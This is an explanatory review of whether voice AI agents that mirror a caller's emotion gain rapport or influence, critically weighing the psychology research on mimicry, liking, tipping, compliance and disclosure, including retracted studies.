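# Affective mirroring by voice AI: rapport, influence and limits

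## What does it mean for an AI to mirror a person's emotion?

Affective mirroring means answering a person with the same kind and strength of emotion that they express. People do it in ordinary conversation, often without noticing, and psychologists have long suspected that it makes the other person feel closer to them. Voice agents, AI systems that hold spoken conversations on customer service lines and in companion apps, can similarly pick up signs of emotion in a caller's voice and adjust their own to suit. Whether this gives an agent, or the company that runs it, any influence over the caller has to be tested, and much of the relevant evidence comes from experiments in which people copied other people.

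Suppose a woman phones her bank's voice agent and says, loudly and fast, that her rent payment left her account on Monday but her landlord has not received it. The agent could get louder and faster too, and say, "That's outrageous, four days and nobody can tell you where your money is!" It could slow down, lower its voice and say, "I'm sorry, that's a horrible thing to have hanging over you. Let's trace it now." Or it could ask for the payment reference in the level voice it uses for everything.

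Only the loud, fast reply mirrors her emotion. The slow, low reply is a complementary response, which deliberately expresses a different emotion from the user's. The level-voiced reply is neither, because it doesn't depend on how she sounds.

### Empathy, flattery and other neighbours

Most people would probably call the calm reply the empathetic one, which is a good reason to distinguish empathy from mirroring. *How do emotionally intelligent individuals react to other people's emotions?* defines empathy broadly, as the capacity to imagine, experience and understand what another person is feeling. Empathy in this sense doesn't require showing the same emotion. Hess, Houde and Fischer, in *Do we mimic what we see or what we know?*, describe someone who cries out of helpless frustration while an empathic observer shows pity. Matching a person's display doesn't prove understanding either, since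 software could copy the caller's loudness without registering that a payment is missing.

Flattery is praise or agreement meant to please. The agent would be flattering the caller without mirroring her if it calmly told her that few customers would have been sharp enough to spot the problem. It could also mirror her exasperation without flattering her, while telling her that she typed the wrong account number. A sentence like "You're absolutely right to be furious with them" does both, because it matches her feeling and endorses her verdict on the bank before anyone has looked at the payment.

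Emotional contagion means catching another's mood by perceiving its expression. Some psychologists treat mimicry as part of contagion, but Hess, Houde and Fischer separate the two. They define mimicry as matching another's outward display and contagion as matching what the other feels, and either can happen without the other. An agent can mirror a caller's outward display whether or not it feels anything, so we can describe its mirroring without settling whether machines have feelings. The caller can still catch a mood from the agent, and an agent that answers anger with anger may leave her angrier.

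Anger also has a target, so an agent can match a caller's angry voice without sharing her anger. *Emotional Mimicry as Social Regulation* (Hess and Fischer, 2013) distinguishes reacting *with* a person's emotion from reacting *to* it. If the agent shouts at the caller because she shouted at it, their voices match, but they are arguing. If it joins her in anger at whoever lost the money, it shares her view of the event, and Hess and Fischer count only this as emotional mimicry. People seem to mimic anger sparingly. In a 1991 field study that Hess and Fischer cite, Hinsz and Tomhave watched people in shopping centres, stores and a library, and saw a matching expression in response to 53% of smiles but only 7% of frowns. The study looked at faces, not voices, but it suggests that an agent that reliably mirrored anger would be doing something strangers seldom do.

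*Mimicry* is the broader term. It means copying another person's gestures, posture, facial expressions, words or voice, usually without that person noticing. Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Cognitive mechanisms for responding to mimicry from others*, use it only for unconscious, spontaneous copying and call deliberate copying "imitation". Neither term fits well when a company has designed an agent to copy people, so "mimicry" here includes deliberate copying too.

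Entrainment (also called convergence or accommodation) occurs when two speakers become more similar in prosody, wording or timing over a conversation. It does not have to involve emotion. For example, two people who settle on the same name for a gadget have entrained.

### How close is a match?

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, speed and rhythm of speech. Much of the difference between the three replies to the caller is in their prosody, and the agent could speak the same sentence in all three ways.

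Researchers often compare the emotion in two voices by placing each on two scales. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes these as valence, which runs from bad to good, and arousal, which runs from sleepy to alert. An angry caller is low on valence and high on arousal, while a delighted caller is high on both. According to *The role of the age and gender*, high arousal goes with a louder voice and higher, more variable pitch, while relatively few studies have explored valence. A person or system that relied on pitch and loudness alone could therefore mistake anger for delight.

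Matching also comes in degrees. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland) illustrates this with speech rate. If a speaker who normally talks at 50 words per minute meets one who talks at 100, moving to 100 is full convergence and moving to 75 is partial. Applied to emotion, the same idea gives the *matching slope*, which is how far the agent's expressed emotion moves when the user's moves by one unit. On the arousal scale, an agent with a slope of 1 rises as much as the user does, one with a slope of 0.5 rises half as much, and one with a slope of 0 does not change. A negative slope means that the agent gets calmer as the user gets more agitated. Calm sympathy and the flat request for a reference could both have an arousal slope of 0, so telling them apart requires the words or the warmth of the voice.

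People may themselves mirror emotion only coarsely. Hess and Fischer reviewed 40 studies of facial mimicry and found good evidence only that people respond to pleasant faces with pleasant expressions and to unpleasant faces with unpleasant ones. They found very little evidence that people copy fear or disgust specifically. Requiring an AI to match both the kind and strength of a person's emotion therefore sets a stricter standard than these studies show people meeting.

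### Where the idea comes from

Speech accommodation theory, which explains why people shift their way of talking towards or away from a listener's, started with accents. In 1973 the social psychologist Howard Giles showed that speakers' accents converge in interviews. In the same year, Giles, Taylor and Bourhis reported an experiment in a bilingual setting. According to the summary in *Speech accommodation theory*, by Giles, Mulac and colleagues, the more effort listeners thought a speaker had made to converge, the more favourably they judged the speaker and the more they converged in return. *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* (Dragojevic, Gasiorek and Giles, 2016) describes a woman who for a while could only whisper and was surprised that other people whispered back.

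The theory held that similarity attracts, so speakers who want approval move towards their listener's way of talking. But it never held that more convergence is always better. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Gallois, Ogay and Giles, 2005) lists two conditions for convergence to be received warmly: the speaker converges to a suitable degree, and the listener credits the speaker with good intent. It adds that where two people have different roles, such as doctor and patient, social norms call for "speech complementarity" instead. A bank's agent and an angry customer seem to have such roles, which is a reason for the agent to reply calmly.

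A second line of research studied physical mimicry. In *The Chameleon Effect*, Chartrand and Bargh (1999) gave that name to people's nonconscious mimicry of the postures, mannerisms and facial expressions of those they are with. Their experiments made deliberately copying participants a popular laboratory treatment.

Research first looked at how people adapt their speech to machines. Székely, Miniota and Hejná (2025), in *Will AI shape the way we speak?*, review studies in which users shifted their pitch, loudness and speaking rate towards those of robots, animated characters and virtual tutors. For a machine to adapt to a user, it has to detect tone, and a voice assistant that first turns speech into text loses most of the user's tone. One solution is to estimate emotion from the user's prosody and add it to the dialogue context, as was done for the virtual-reality agent described in *Reading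 the Mood Behind Words* (2026). Another is to use a speech-to-speech model, which responds to speech with speech without first reducing the user's voice to text. Accommodation theory now also covers talk between people and machines, which Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, include in the theory's seventh stage, the digital age.

### The chain from tone to influence

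The worry about mirroring agents depends on a sequence of four steps:

1. The agent detects the user's emotion.
2. It answers with a matching emotion.
3. The user likes or trusts it more because of the match.
4. Because of that liking or trust, the user complies with a request or discloses something private.

*Compliance* here means doing what one is asked, such as buying, donating or helping. *Self-disclosure* means sharing private information about oneself with a person or machine. Neither is bad in itself. For example, a caller who wants her money found complies when she gives the agent her payment reference.

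Each step needs its own evidence. Detection is less reliable than it may sound. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) reviews nearly three decades of research and concludes that the mapping between acoustics and emotional states remains unclear. An influential early study of 14 emotional states could describe hot anger as a high, bright voice with limited changes in pitch, but had much less success with cold anger. A caller who goes quiet and cold may therefore be harder to read than one who shouts. Anyone with recordings of both voices can measure whether the agent then matches the caller.

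Showing that matching causes liking requires experiments that randomly assign people to a partner who mirrors them or one who does not. Observation alone cannot settle the question, because people also copy those they already like. *Rapport* is the felt ease and closeness of an interaction, but Drolet and Morris conceptualise it as a state that *arises through* the convergence of expressive behaviour. On that account, matching produces rapport more or less by definition, so a useful experiment has to measure matching and rapport separately.

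Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, break rapport into mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. They propose that positivity is very important when people have just met, and that coordination becomes more important as they get to know each other. If so, matching a caller's anger is an odd way to open a first call, because it coordinates with the caller but offers little warmth. They also note that someone who feels no warmth or interest can still display the cues, and the other person may feel rapport anyway. Coordination, they add, is harder for people to fake because they have less conscious control over it, though this may not apply to software.

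More matching may not make people like the mimic more. In *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*, Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023) suggest there may be a "sweet spot", with too much copying as unwelcome as too little. They also report that people dislike a mimic when they notice the copying.

To test the last step, researchers have to record what people do, such as whether they buy, sign or disclose something. Ratings of how persuasive the agent seemed are weaker evidence. The effect of the whole chain can also be smaller than the effect of any single step. Suppose mirroring raises liking by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), and each standard deviation of liking raises compliance by 0.3 standard deviations. If liking is the only route, mirroring raises compliance by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations, which a small experiment would probably miss.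 Mirroring may also work by other routes, such as building trust without liking or making a conversation run more smoothly so that a request feels natural.

### Reading the statistics

Most of the experiments compare a group whose partner copied them with a group whose partner did not. *Effect size d* is the difference between the two group averages, in standard deviations. If copied participants rate their partner 5.5 out of 7 on average, the others give 5.0, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, then *d* is 0.5. If the ratings are also bell-shaped, a random member of the copied group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if copying had no effect. A *d* of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

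Some papers report *eta squared* instead, the share of all the variation in scores that the treatment accounts for. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

Hale and Hamilton write that even the studies that found copying increases liking report small effects, with eta squared close to 0.1. That converts to a *d* of about 0.67, which is above medium by the usual rule of thumb, although 90% of the variation still comes from elsewhere.

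A *Bayes factor* is how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A factor of 6 for an effect means that the data are six times as probable if the effect exists as if it does not. A factor of 1/6 means that they are six times as probable if it does not exist, and a factor near 1 means that the data don't favor either hypothesis. An ordinary significance test doesn't distinguish the last two cases, so a non-significant result may mean that copying has no effect or only that the study had too few participants. The Bayes factor depends on how large the researchers assumed the effect would be if it exists, so two teams can compute different values from the same data.

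*Preregistration* means that researchers file their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect data. It guards against testing many outcomes and reporting only the ones that look significant. A team that measures ten unrelated outcomes (such as liking, trust, smoothness and tips) and tests each at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result even if copying has no effect on any of them.

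*Publication bias* is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results, and Hale and Hamilton warn that their own tally of studies on liking leaves out unpublished failures. The bias also inflates the effects that are published. Suppose the true effect is a *d* of 0.2, and many teams each test it with 20 people per group. At that sample size, a result is significant only if the observed *d* is at least 0.64. If journals publish only significant results, every published study that finds the effect will overstate it at least threefold.

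## Does being mimicked make people like the mimic?

Much of the belief that copying people makes them like you comes from one paper by Chartrand and Bargh. Only the second of its three experiments tested that belief. The other two examined how much people copy others, which is a separate question because people might copy each other without liking each other more for it.

### The three chameleon experiments

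In all three experiments, a student and a confederate (an assistant posing as another participant) took turns describing photographs cut from magazines.

In Experiment 1, 35 students each sat with two confederates in turn. One confederate kept rubbing their face and the other kept shaking a foot, and one smiled while the other did not. Judges then watched videos that showed only the students. The students smiled 1.03 times a minute with the smiling confederate and 0.36 times with the other. They rubbed their faces more with the face-rubber (p < .025) and shook their feet more with the foot-shaker, although the difference in foot-shaking just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). When asked afterwards, no student mentioned noticing either habit.

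Experiment 2 reversed the roles. For 15 minutes, the confederate either mirrored the student's posture, movements and mannerisms or sat in a relaxed, neutral position with both feet on the floor. The 37 students in the mirrored group rated the confederate's likability at 6.62 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.91 among the other 35 (p = .02, *d* ≈ 0.56). They also thought the interaction had gone more smoothly (6.76 against 6.02, p = .05). Only one of the 37 noticed that the confederate was sitting in the same position as her, and she didn't think she was being copied.

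The confederates knew whom they were copying, so they might have been nicer to those students in other ways. To check, Chartrand and Bargh had judges rate recordings of 22 sessions for eye contact, smiling, friendliness and apparent liking. The ratings did not differ significantly between conditions, and three of the four were slightly lower in the copying sessions. With eleven sessions per condition, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but the ratings gave no sign that the confederates were nicer when copying.

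The confederates in Experiment 2 also kept a neutral face and avoided eye contact throughout. They copied posture and fidgeting but no emotion, so the experiment, which is the best-known evidence that mimicry raises liking, did not test affective mirroring.

Experiment 3 tested whether some people copy more than others. This time the confederate rubbed her face and shook her foot while working with each of 50 students. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about taking other people's perspectives rubbed their faces 1.30 times a minute, against 0.85 for low scorers, and shook their feet 0.40 times a minute, against 0.29. Scores for sympathetic concern made no such difference. The reported analysis compares raw rates, without Experiment 1's correction for how much each student fidgeted when alone, so perspective-takers may just fidget more.

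Förster, Felser and Röseler repeated Experiment 1 and reported partial success in *Replication of the Chameleon Effect (Chartrand & Bargh, 1999, Study 1)*. They preregistered the study and began collecting data in November 2022. According to the entry for Chartrand and Bargh in an online atlas of replications hosted by the open-science group FORRT, participants mimicked smiling but not foot shaking or face rubbing. Smiling is arguably the weakest evidence of mimicry among the three, because people return smiles out of politeness. The replication didn't test whether people like a stranger who copies them, so it neither supports nor weakens the result of Experiment 2.

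### Ten attempts to find the effect again

Hale and Hamilton tabulated ten later studies that measured liking after mimicry. Five found a direct effect. Two found a partial effect. In one, liking rose among cooperative participants but not among self-interested ones. In the other, it rose for one virtual character but not for a second that mimicked in the same way. The remaining three, two debates and a business negotiation, found no effect.

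The effects in the positive studies, mostly equivalent to the *d* of about 0.67 calculated earlier, are a little larger than the original result. It is doubtful that the true effect is so large, because half of the studies did not clearly find one and studies of this size tend to exaggerate any effect they find.

The ten studies had 62 participants on average, or about 31 per group in a two-group design. At that size, a difference is significant only if the observed *d* is at least 0.51 (an eta squared of about 0.06). Such studies would detect a true *d* of 0.67 nearly three quarters of the time and a true *d* of 0.3 about a fifth of the time. A success rate of one half would fit a true *d* of roughly 0.5 if every study was published. If researchers left some failures unpublished, the true *d* is probably lower. This estimate is rough because the studies differed in their tasks and in how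 long the copying lasted (from under a minute to 45 minutes).

Hale and Hamilton write that detecting an effect size (eta squared) of 0.1 takes 120 participants per group. This seems to be a mistake for 120 in total, which would give a 95% chance of detecting the effect. Even if 120 in total is enough, the average study had only about half the participants it needed.

Later results are mixed. *How choice and motor mimicry affect affiliation*, a brain-imaging paper on being copied, describes attempts to replicate the benefits of mimicry as often inconsistent, with effects that tend to be small. In *Experiences of mimicry in eating disorders*, which compared people with and without a history of eating disorders, participants rated a confederate who mimicked them as *less* likable. The paper gives a p-value of .034, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to about .07 on the usual two-sided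 test, so this is weak evidence of a reversal.

By contrast, *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reports a very large effect in an experiment with about 650 participants. On a seven-point scale, liking averaged 4.92 with mimicry and 3.66 without it, a *d* of about 1. Chance doesn't produce a gap that large in a sample that size, so small samples can't be the whole reason some published effects are large. It therefore makes sense to ask what the experimenters compared mimicry with.

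### The problem with the control group

An experiment that compares a mimic with someone who sits still can appear to show that mimicry raises liking, even if the only effect was that stillness lowered it. You might well like someone less if they kept both feet on the floor and hardly moved during a fifteen-minute conversation than if they shifted about and scratched their chin when you did.

*The Reverse Chameleon Effect* gives three reasons to expect that the usual comparison between mimicry and no mimicry makes mimicry look more effective than it is. Confederates know which condition they are in, so their expectations can affect how they behave. Avoiding mimicry may also be harder than mimicking, and participants may sense the strain. And if people normally mimic each other, as chameleon-effect researchers maintain, a conversation without mimicry is an unusual treatment rather than a neutral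 baseline.

Chartrand and Bargh anticipated part of this and told their confederates to sit in a relaxed way in both conditions. That would make the control confederate less stiff, but it wouldn't make her responsive.

A better test adds a confederate who reacts without copying. In *Mimicry or Responsiveness?*, Kulesza, Muniak and colleagues (2023) did this with faces. A recorded voice told each of 62 students to make an angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad or surprised face every nine seconds for seven minutes. On a screen, an actress in a prerecorded film appeared to be guessing which emotion the student was showing. Before writing down each guess, she made the same face as the student, showed a different emotion or kept her face still.

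Average liking was 5.79 out of 7 for the actress who copied, 5.33 for the one who made the wrong face and 4.79 for the one who made no face. Copying clearly raised liking compared with making no face (p = .002, *d* = 0.96). According to the abstract, copying beat both controls, but in the results section the difference between copying and the wrong face wasn't significant (p = .127). Neither was the difference between the wrong face and no face (p = .086). Kulesza and colleagues conclude that copying raises liking and that its absence doesn't lower it, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. The wrong-face average is about halfway between the other two, so reacting at all may account for about half of the gap and copying for the other half. With about 20 students per group, the experiment would usually miss effects of this size.

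Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research*, ran a much larger test, face to face, with 538 participants. Psychology students acted as confederates and interviewed each participant for seven minutes about their academic experience. Those assigned to mimic copied every second movement after a delay of about two seconds. The others behaved in one of four ways:

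| What the confederate did | Participants | Median liking (1 to 7) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copied the participant's movements | 235 | 5.86 |
| Moved naturally without copying | 81 | 5.71 |
| Had no instructions about movement | 74 | 5.71 |
| Snapped fingers or rotated a pen | 72 | 5.43 |
| Sat still | 76 | 4.79 |

Participants liked the copying confederates more than those who stayed still (p < .001) or snapped their fingers (p = .008), but not detectably more than those who moved naturally or had no instructions (p > .5 for both). They also liked the last two groups more than the still confederates, as we'd expect if stillness puts people off.

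This comparison probably had enough participants to detect a *d* of 0.5 between copying and natural movement, but it could easily have missed one of 0.2. Nobody filmed the interviews, so we don't know how well the student confederates followed their instructions. Only two confederates handled the uninstructed condition, and they may have mimicked people spontaneously. If so, the result suggests that deliberate copying adds little to the mimicry that occurs anyway.

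Stiff controls don't explain all of the positive results. In four of the five positive studies in Hale and Hamilton's table, the comparison confederate moved or otherwise behaved normally but avoided copying, and the studies still reported effects of around 0.7. Researchers also disagree about whether a reaction has to match the person's movement at all. Hale and Hamilton cite one experiment in which people responded well to movements that followed their own, whatever form those movements took, and others in which mimicry worked better than a non-matching reaction.

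The choice of baseline matters a great deal for a voice agent, because an agent that mirrors a caller's distress might do better than one that speaks in a monotone simply because it reacts to her. A calm, sympathetic agent reacts to her too, but none of these experiments compared mimicry with a reply chosen to suit the other person's feelings. The wrong face in the Polish experiment was a mismatch and was not chosen for that purpose.

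### Pooling the studies

Trzmielewska and colleagues also pooled the results of 18 comparisons in a small meta-analysis, which gave an average *d* of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.05). This result appears stronger than the original experiment's, and it fits poorly with a literature in which five of ten studies did not find a direct effect.

The results behind this average vary widely, and chance doesn't explain about 75% of the variation between studies. The true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 1.7. A test for publication bias found no clear sign of it, but such tests can easily miss it with only 18 results. The paper describes no systematic search for studies, and it leaves out the experiments with virtual characters and the negotiation study that found no effect.

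At least one entry also looks wrong. The analysis uses a *d* of 0.62 for a debate experiment by van Swol with 54 participants, but lists a p-value of .64. An effect that large in a sample of that size should have been significant, so the two numbers can hardly describe the same comparison. Hale and Hamilton list the same pair, which suggests that the problem comes from the original article or from how both teams read it.

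The table behind the meta-analysis lists the kind of control each study used, which makes it more informative than the pooled figure. Effects average about 1.0 in the 11 comparisons with a still or blank-faced confederate and about 0.56 in the seven with a confederate who moved naturally, as the control-group problem would lead us to expect. However, Kulesza is an author of seven of the 11 studies with still controls, so something else about that team's procedure might produce large effects. Still, 0.56 is probably closer than 0.85 to the effect of mimicry itself, and counting unpublished failures could lower it further. The 2024 experiment, which the meta-analysis doesn't include, found no detectable advantage for mimicry over a natural control.

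### Does it matter which emotion the mimic copies?

People probably like a mimic more for copying a smile than for copying a scowl, because a copied smile is almost by definition friendly and a copied scowl may be aimed at the person who scowled first.

The experiments on liking barely address this. Kulesza and colleagues measured liking only once, after the actress had copied all six emotions, so we can't tell from their data whether copying some emotions increased liking and copying others reduced it. The students were also posing, and someone who makes an angry face because a recording told them to isn't in the same state as a caller whose rent has gone missing. And because the actress was meant to be guessing the emotion, students may have taken a matching face as a sign that she had guessed right, and liked her for understanding them or for being good at the game.

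One study in Hale and Hamilton's table came closer to everyday affective mirroring. Confederates asked people for travel directions and copied their facial expressions, vocal expressions and posture for 43 seconds on average. Liking rose only among the 27 participants the researchers had classed as cooperative. Because the confederates copied all three at once, the effect of the voice or face alone is unknown.

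Research on which emotions people copy offers some indirect evidence. *Emotional Mimicry in Social Context* argues that emotional mimicry serves to bring people together, so it should occur only when the other person's expression can pass as friendly or when copying it would help the two bond. In *I looked at you, you looked at me, I smiled at you*, participants viewed faces wearing clear glasses or sunglasses. They copied happiness, sadness and anger more strongly when there was eye contact. They copied disgust when sunglasses hid the eyes, but tended to show the opposite expression when there was eye contact. A plausible explanation is that disgust feels like an insult when it comes from someone looking straight at you, so people don't copy it.

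These findings are about the person who mimics, and the person being mimicked might react differently. But they suggest that an emotional expression communicates something that a posture, such as crossed legs, does not. If so, the effect of copying someone's anger can't be reliably predicted from the effect of copying their posture, and there is more reason to expect a benefit from matching a cheerful caller than a furious one.

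### Who copies whom

Mimicry also seems to work better from some people than from others. In a study by Dalton and colleagues, described by Hale and Hamilton, confederates of the participant's own race or another race either mimicked the participant or did not. Participants then took a Stroop test, which involves naming the ink colour of words that spell other colours, as a measure of mental fatigue. Compared with no mimicry, mimicry left participants less drained when the confederate was of their own race and more drained when the confederate was of another race. In another experiment, participants were more drained after a "leader" mimicked them than after a "follower" did.

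Mimicry may also work better when the mimic seems interested in the other person. Leander and colleagues found benefits when the confederate acted in a friendly way but not when she was focused on the task. Hale and Hamilton suggest that mimicry helps only where people expect it, which would explain all these results. This fits evidence that people mimic friends and members of their own group more than strangers and rivals. If they are right, a customer who expects a machine to be businesslike may not respond well to one that copies her mood.

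Personality and culture also seem to matter. People who see themselves as highly independent judged a room to be colder after someone had mimicked them, while people who define themselves through their relationships judged it colder after someone had not. The researchers treated feeling cold as a sign of social discomfort. In interviews, US Latino participants, but not US Anglo participants, felt anxious when the interviewer did not mirror them. For the Latino group, some of the difference between the mirrored and unmirrored interviews therefore came from the harm done by not mirroring, so the control-group problem may be more serious in some cultures than in others. Socially anxious women rated mimicking and non-mimicking virtual characters about equally, so they seem to get little from mimicry.

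The evidence for any one of these moderators is too weak to rely on heavily. Several of the studies measured fatigue or room temperature instead of liking, and the groups were often tiny. The study with travel directions, for instance, compared 27 cooperative people with 22 self-interested people, and groups of that size can easily differ by chance.

Noticing the mimicry probably also changes its effect on liking, but most experiments can't show how much. Researchers commonly drop participants who notice, as Hale and Hamilton point out, so the published averages mostly describe undetected mimicry. Those averages may not apply to an agent that talks to millions of people, including some who notice.

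Mimicry may make people like the mimic more even when the mimic has a bad reputation. In the large experiment on moral character, *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, participants rated a person whose past behavior was moral, immoral, or neither. They liked the immoral person less than the moral one (3.65 on average, against 4.75). Mimicry raised liking across the three conditions combined, and the size of the gain did not differ detectably between them (p = .158).

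## Does being mimicked make people comply or disclose more?

People can like someone who mimics them without doing anything for that person, so researchers have also tested whether mimicry changes behavior. They have measured tips, sales, negotiating points, help picking up dropped pens, and answers to intimate questions. In most of these studies the mimic copied words or gestures, and in very few did the mimic copy emotion, so even the strongest results are indirect evidence about an agent that matches a caller's distress.

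### Tips

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Mimicry for money* (Van Baaren and colleagues, 2003), a waitress at an American-style restaurant in the southern Netherlands repeated the orders of half her customers word for word. To the others she said something cheerful such as "Coming right up!", according to *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003), which relays a report in *Nature*. Her average tip almost doubled when she repeated the order, to nearly 3 guilders (about US$1.20 at the time). The sample was presumably 59 customers or tables. ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?* describes it as 59 "waitstaff", but the study's abstract mentions only one waitress.

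Saying "Coming right up!" may have annoyed customers and lowered the control group's tips. In a second experiment, van Baaren and colleagues also recorded the average tip before the experiment began, and tips with mimicry were higher than that baseline too. This partly solves the control-group problem, but other things could have changed after the baseline was recorded, and the waitress still knew whom she was copying.

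Customers may also have tipped more because hearing their order repeated reassured them that the waitress had heard it correctly, which a cheerful phrase wouldn't do. In a follow-up in the *Cornell Hotel and Restaurant Administration Quarterly*, van Baaren therefore made sure that every customer knew the waitress had understood the order. Waitresses repeated it verbatim, paraphrased it or, in one test, wrote it down in front of the customer. Verbatim repetition still brought larger tips than either alternative. Dutch restaurants add a service charge to the bill, so a tip there is a fairly good sign that the customer was pleased.

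The follow-up rules out the simplest reassurance explanation, that customers only want to know the waitress was listening. It doesn't rule out that they want to know she got every detail right. Customers can't check that by watching her write, and a paraphrase may not confirm it either. A fairer comparison would let them read the written order.

Kulesza's team later got a similar result in a 2019 restaurant study. *Temporal Aspects of Mimicry and Costs of Mimicry* (Hipsz, Muniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers whom the waitress mimicked in that study left twice as much in tips on average as the control group. It adds that even a single act of mimicry, at the start or end of the meal, made customers more likely to tip. Two teams have now found that tips about double, which makes tipping the best-supported of these outcomes.

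Neither result shows that matching a customer's mood brings in more money. Later papers have made this less clear. For example, *Early words that work* (Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur, 2011) cites the Dutch experiment as one in which waitresses copied customers' "tone of voice", but the experiment's abstract describes only repeating orders word for word.

### Helping and giving

In 2004 van Baaren and colleagues tested whether mimicry makes people more helpful. An experimenter sat opposite each participant while they evaluated advertisements together, and copied the posture of half of them. The experimenter then dropped six pens, as if by accident. *Mimicry and Honesty* (Guéguen, 2013) reports that all of the mimicked participants picked up pens, compared with 33% of the others. In a second study, mimicked participants also gave more to a charity that the experimenter introduced, according to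 *Of Chameleons and Consumption* (Tanner, Ferraro and colleagues, 2008).

Even if mimicry raises liking by about half a standard deviation, we wouldn't expect that to increase the share of people who helped in the pen experiment from a third to 100%. Either mimicry affects helping mostly through something other than liking, or the sample was unusually helpful by chance.

*Mimicry and Propagation of Prosocial Behavior in a Natural Setting* reports an experiment on 210 passers-by in a busy street. Confederates asked them for directions and copied either their words alone, their words and movements, or nothing. Further down the street, a second confederate asked the same people for money. The design is good because the person asking for money hadn't mimicked anyone. But the study comes from Nicolas Guéguen's group, whose work has serious problems of its own (see below), so it adds little independent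 support.

### Buying

In two of Tanner and colleagues' experiments, a facilitator introduced participants to a new snack while either mimicking them or not. The researchers recorded how much participants ate and what they thought of the snack. The results supported the idea that being mimicked can influence product preferences.

In one of the two experiments, some facilitators also disclosed a personal interest in the participants' opinion of the snack. Tanner and colleagues predicted that this would make people more obliging rather than more wary, because they think mimicry works by making people want to help. On that theory, a customer who knows that the salesperson needs the sale should be more willing to buy.

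Three field studies also found that people responded more favourably when mimicked. Hipsz and colleagues list a 2014 experiment by Kulesza's team in which mimicked customers tended to buy more, and one from 2023 in which people were more willing to let a lawyer represent them if the lawyer mimicked them. In another, technicians installing cable television mimicked customers for five, ten or fifteen minutes, and five minutes was enough to raise ratings of the service. All three come from the group whose experiments on liking produced unusually large effects, so an outside replication would be more informative than a fourth study from the same team.

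Guéguen's group also reported higher sales when shop staff mimicked customers. *The Effects of Incidental Similarity with a Stranger on Mimicry Behavior* (Guéguen, 2012) gives two conflicting descriptions of that study, one in which sellers mimicked buyers and another in which buyers mimicked sellers.

*The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* also provides some evidence on persuasion. It describes an experiment in which a confederate spent ten minutes disagreeing with each participant about a proposed campus pub, copying the gestures of some. Confederates came across as more persuasive when they mimicked participants, but this doesn't necessarily mean that participants changed their minds.

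### Negotiation

In face-to-face negotiations, Maddux, Mullen and Galinsky (2008) found that mimicry helped negotiators discover compatible interests and reach deals. Swaab and colleagues then tested mimicry in text chat, where there is no posture or voice to copy. In their first experiment, 66 MBA students in Thailand negotiated a job offer in pairs. Some of the students playing recruiters were told to copy the candidate's wording, jargon and emoticons during either the first or the last ten minutes.

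| Recruiters' instructions | Recruiters' average points |
|---|---:|
| Mimic in the first ten minutes | 6,182 |
| Mimic in the last ten minutes | 4,345 |
| No mimicry | 4,691 |

The early mimics did significantly better than the late ones (p = .012), but their lead over the control group just missed significance (p = .056), with only 11 pairs per group. The instructions also didn't work very well. Early mimics reported copying 35% of the time in the first ten minutes, while late mimics, who were supposed to wait until the end, reported 28%. Such a small difference in early mimicry seems unlikely to explain a difference of 1,800 points.

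The second experiment used 48 executive MBA students, mostly Dutch, and early mimics again did better than late ones (6,183 points against 4,758, p = .037). This time the experiment had no control group, so we can't tell whether early mimicry helped or late mimicry hurt. Transcripts of the first ten minutes contained only about three copied phrases from early mimics and one from late mimics.

Swaab and colleagues report that trust accounted for the advantage. If so, trusting the recruiter hurt candidates in the second experiment. They scored 4,867 points when the recruiter mimicked them early and 6,542 when the mimicry came late, while the pair's combined score didn't differ, so the recruiters' extra points came from the candidates. In Thailand, by contrast, candidates had no detectable loss.

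### Private disclosure and the Guéguen papers

There is a reasonable argument that people would confide in a mimic. Mimicry might create closeness, and *Nonverbal mimicry eliciting information*, from the British security research centre CREST, notes that closeness predicts willingness to share information better than age, sex or frequency of contact does. But much of the direct evidence comes from Guéguen, a marketing professor at the Université de Bretagne-Sud.

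In one of his studies, a woman asked female students increasingly intimate questions about their sexual behaviour. The students answered more questions when she mimicked them. *Mimicry and Honesty* reports an experiment in which interviewers approached 80 students on campus and mimicked half of them during warm-up questions. The interviewers then stopped mimicking and asked how often the students did environmentally friendly things. The mimicked students reported doing them less often, averaging 2.70 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.26 for the others (*d* ≈ 0.85).

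Guéguen interprets this as honesty but concedes that the interpretation is speculative, and nobody checked what the students really did at home. The printed means and standard deviations are also strange, because they imply that nearly nine in ten answers were "no" or "all the time" and hardly any were "sometimes" or a plain "yes".

Others have found much more serious problems in his work. The researchers Nick Brown and James Heathers published a critique of ten of his papers in 2017. His university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019, but journals have since retracted several of his papers. In February 2025 one journal retracted five at once, none of them about mimicry. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* lists the reasons, including implausible methods, missing ethics approval, and implausible or wrongly analysed data.

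His mimicry papers now fall into three groups:

- The journal *Social Influence* retracted "Mimicry and Seduction" in December 2024, as its *Statement of Retraction* (2024) records. This was the speed-dating study in which men preferred women who mimicked them. The journal had already issued an expression of concern about the reliability of the data, ethical consent and replicability, as Retraction Watch reported.
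- A 2008 paper with Angélique Martin, on imitation and seduction, carries an expression of concern. An investigator recommended retracting it. The editors, Darnon and Klein (2019), in *Expression of Concern Regarding Six Articles by Dr. Nicolas Guéguen*, decided against this, partly because research standards had changed since he published it.
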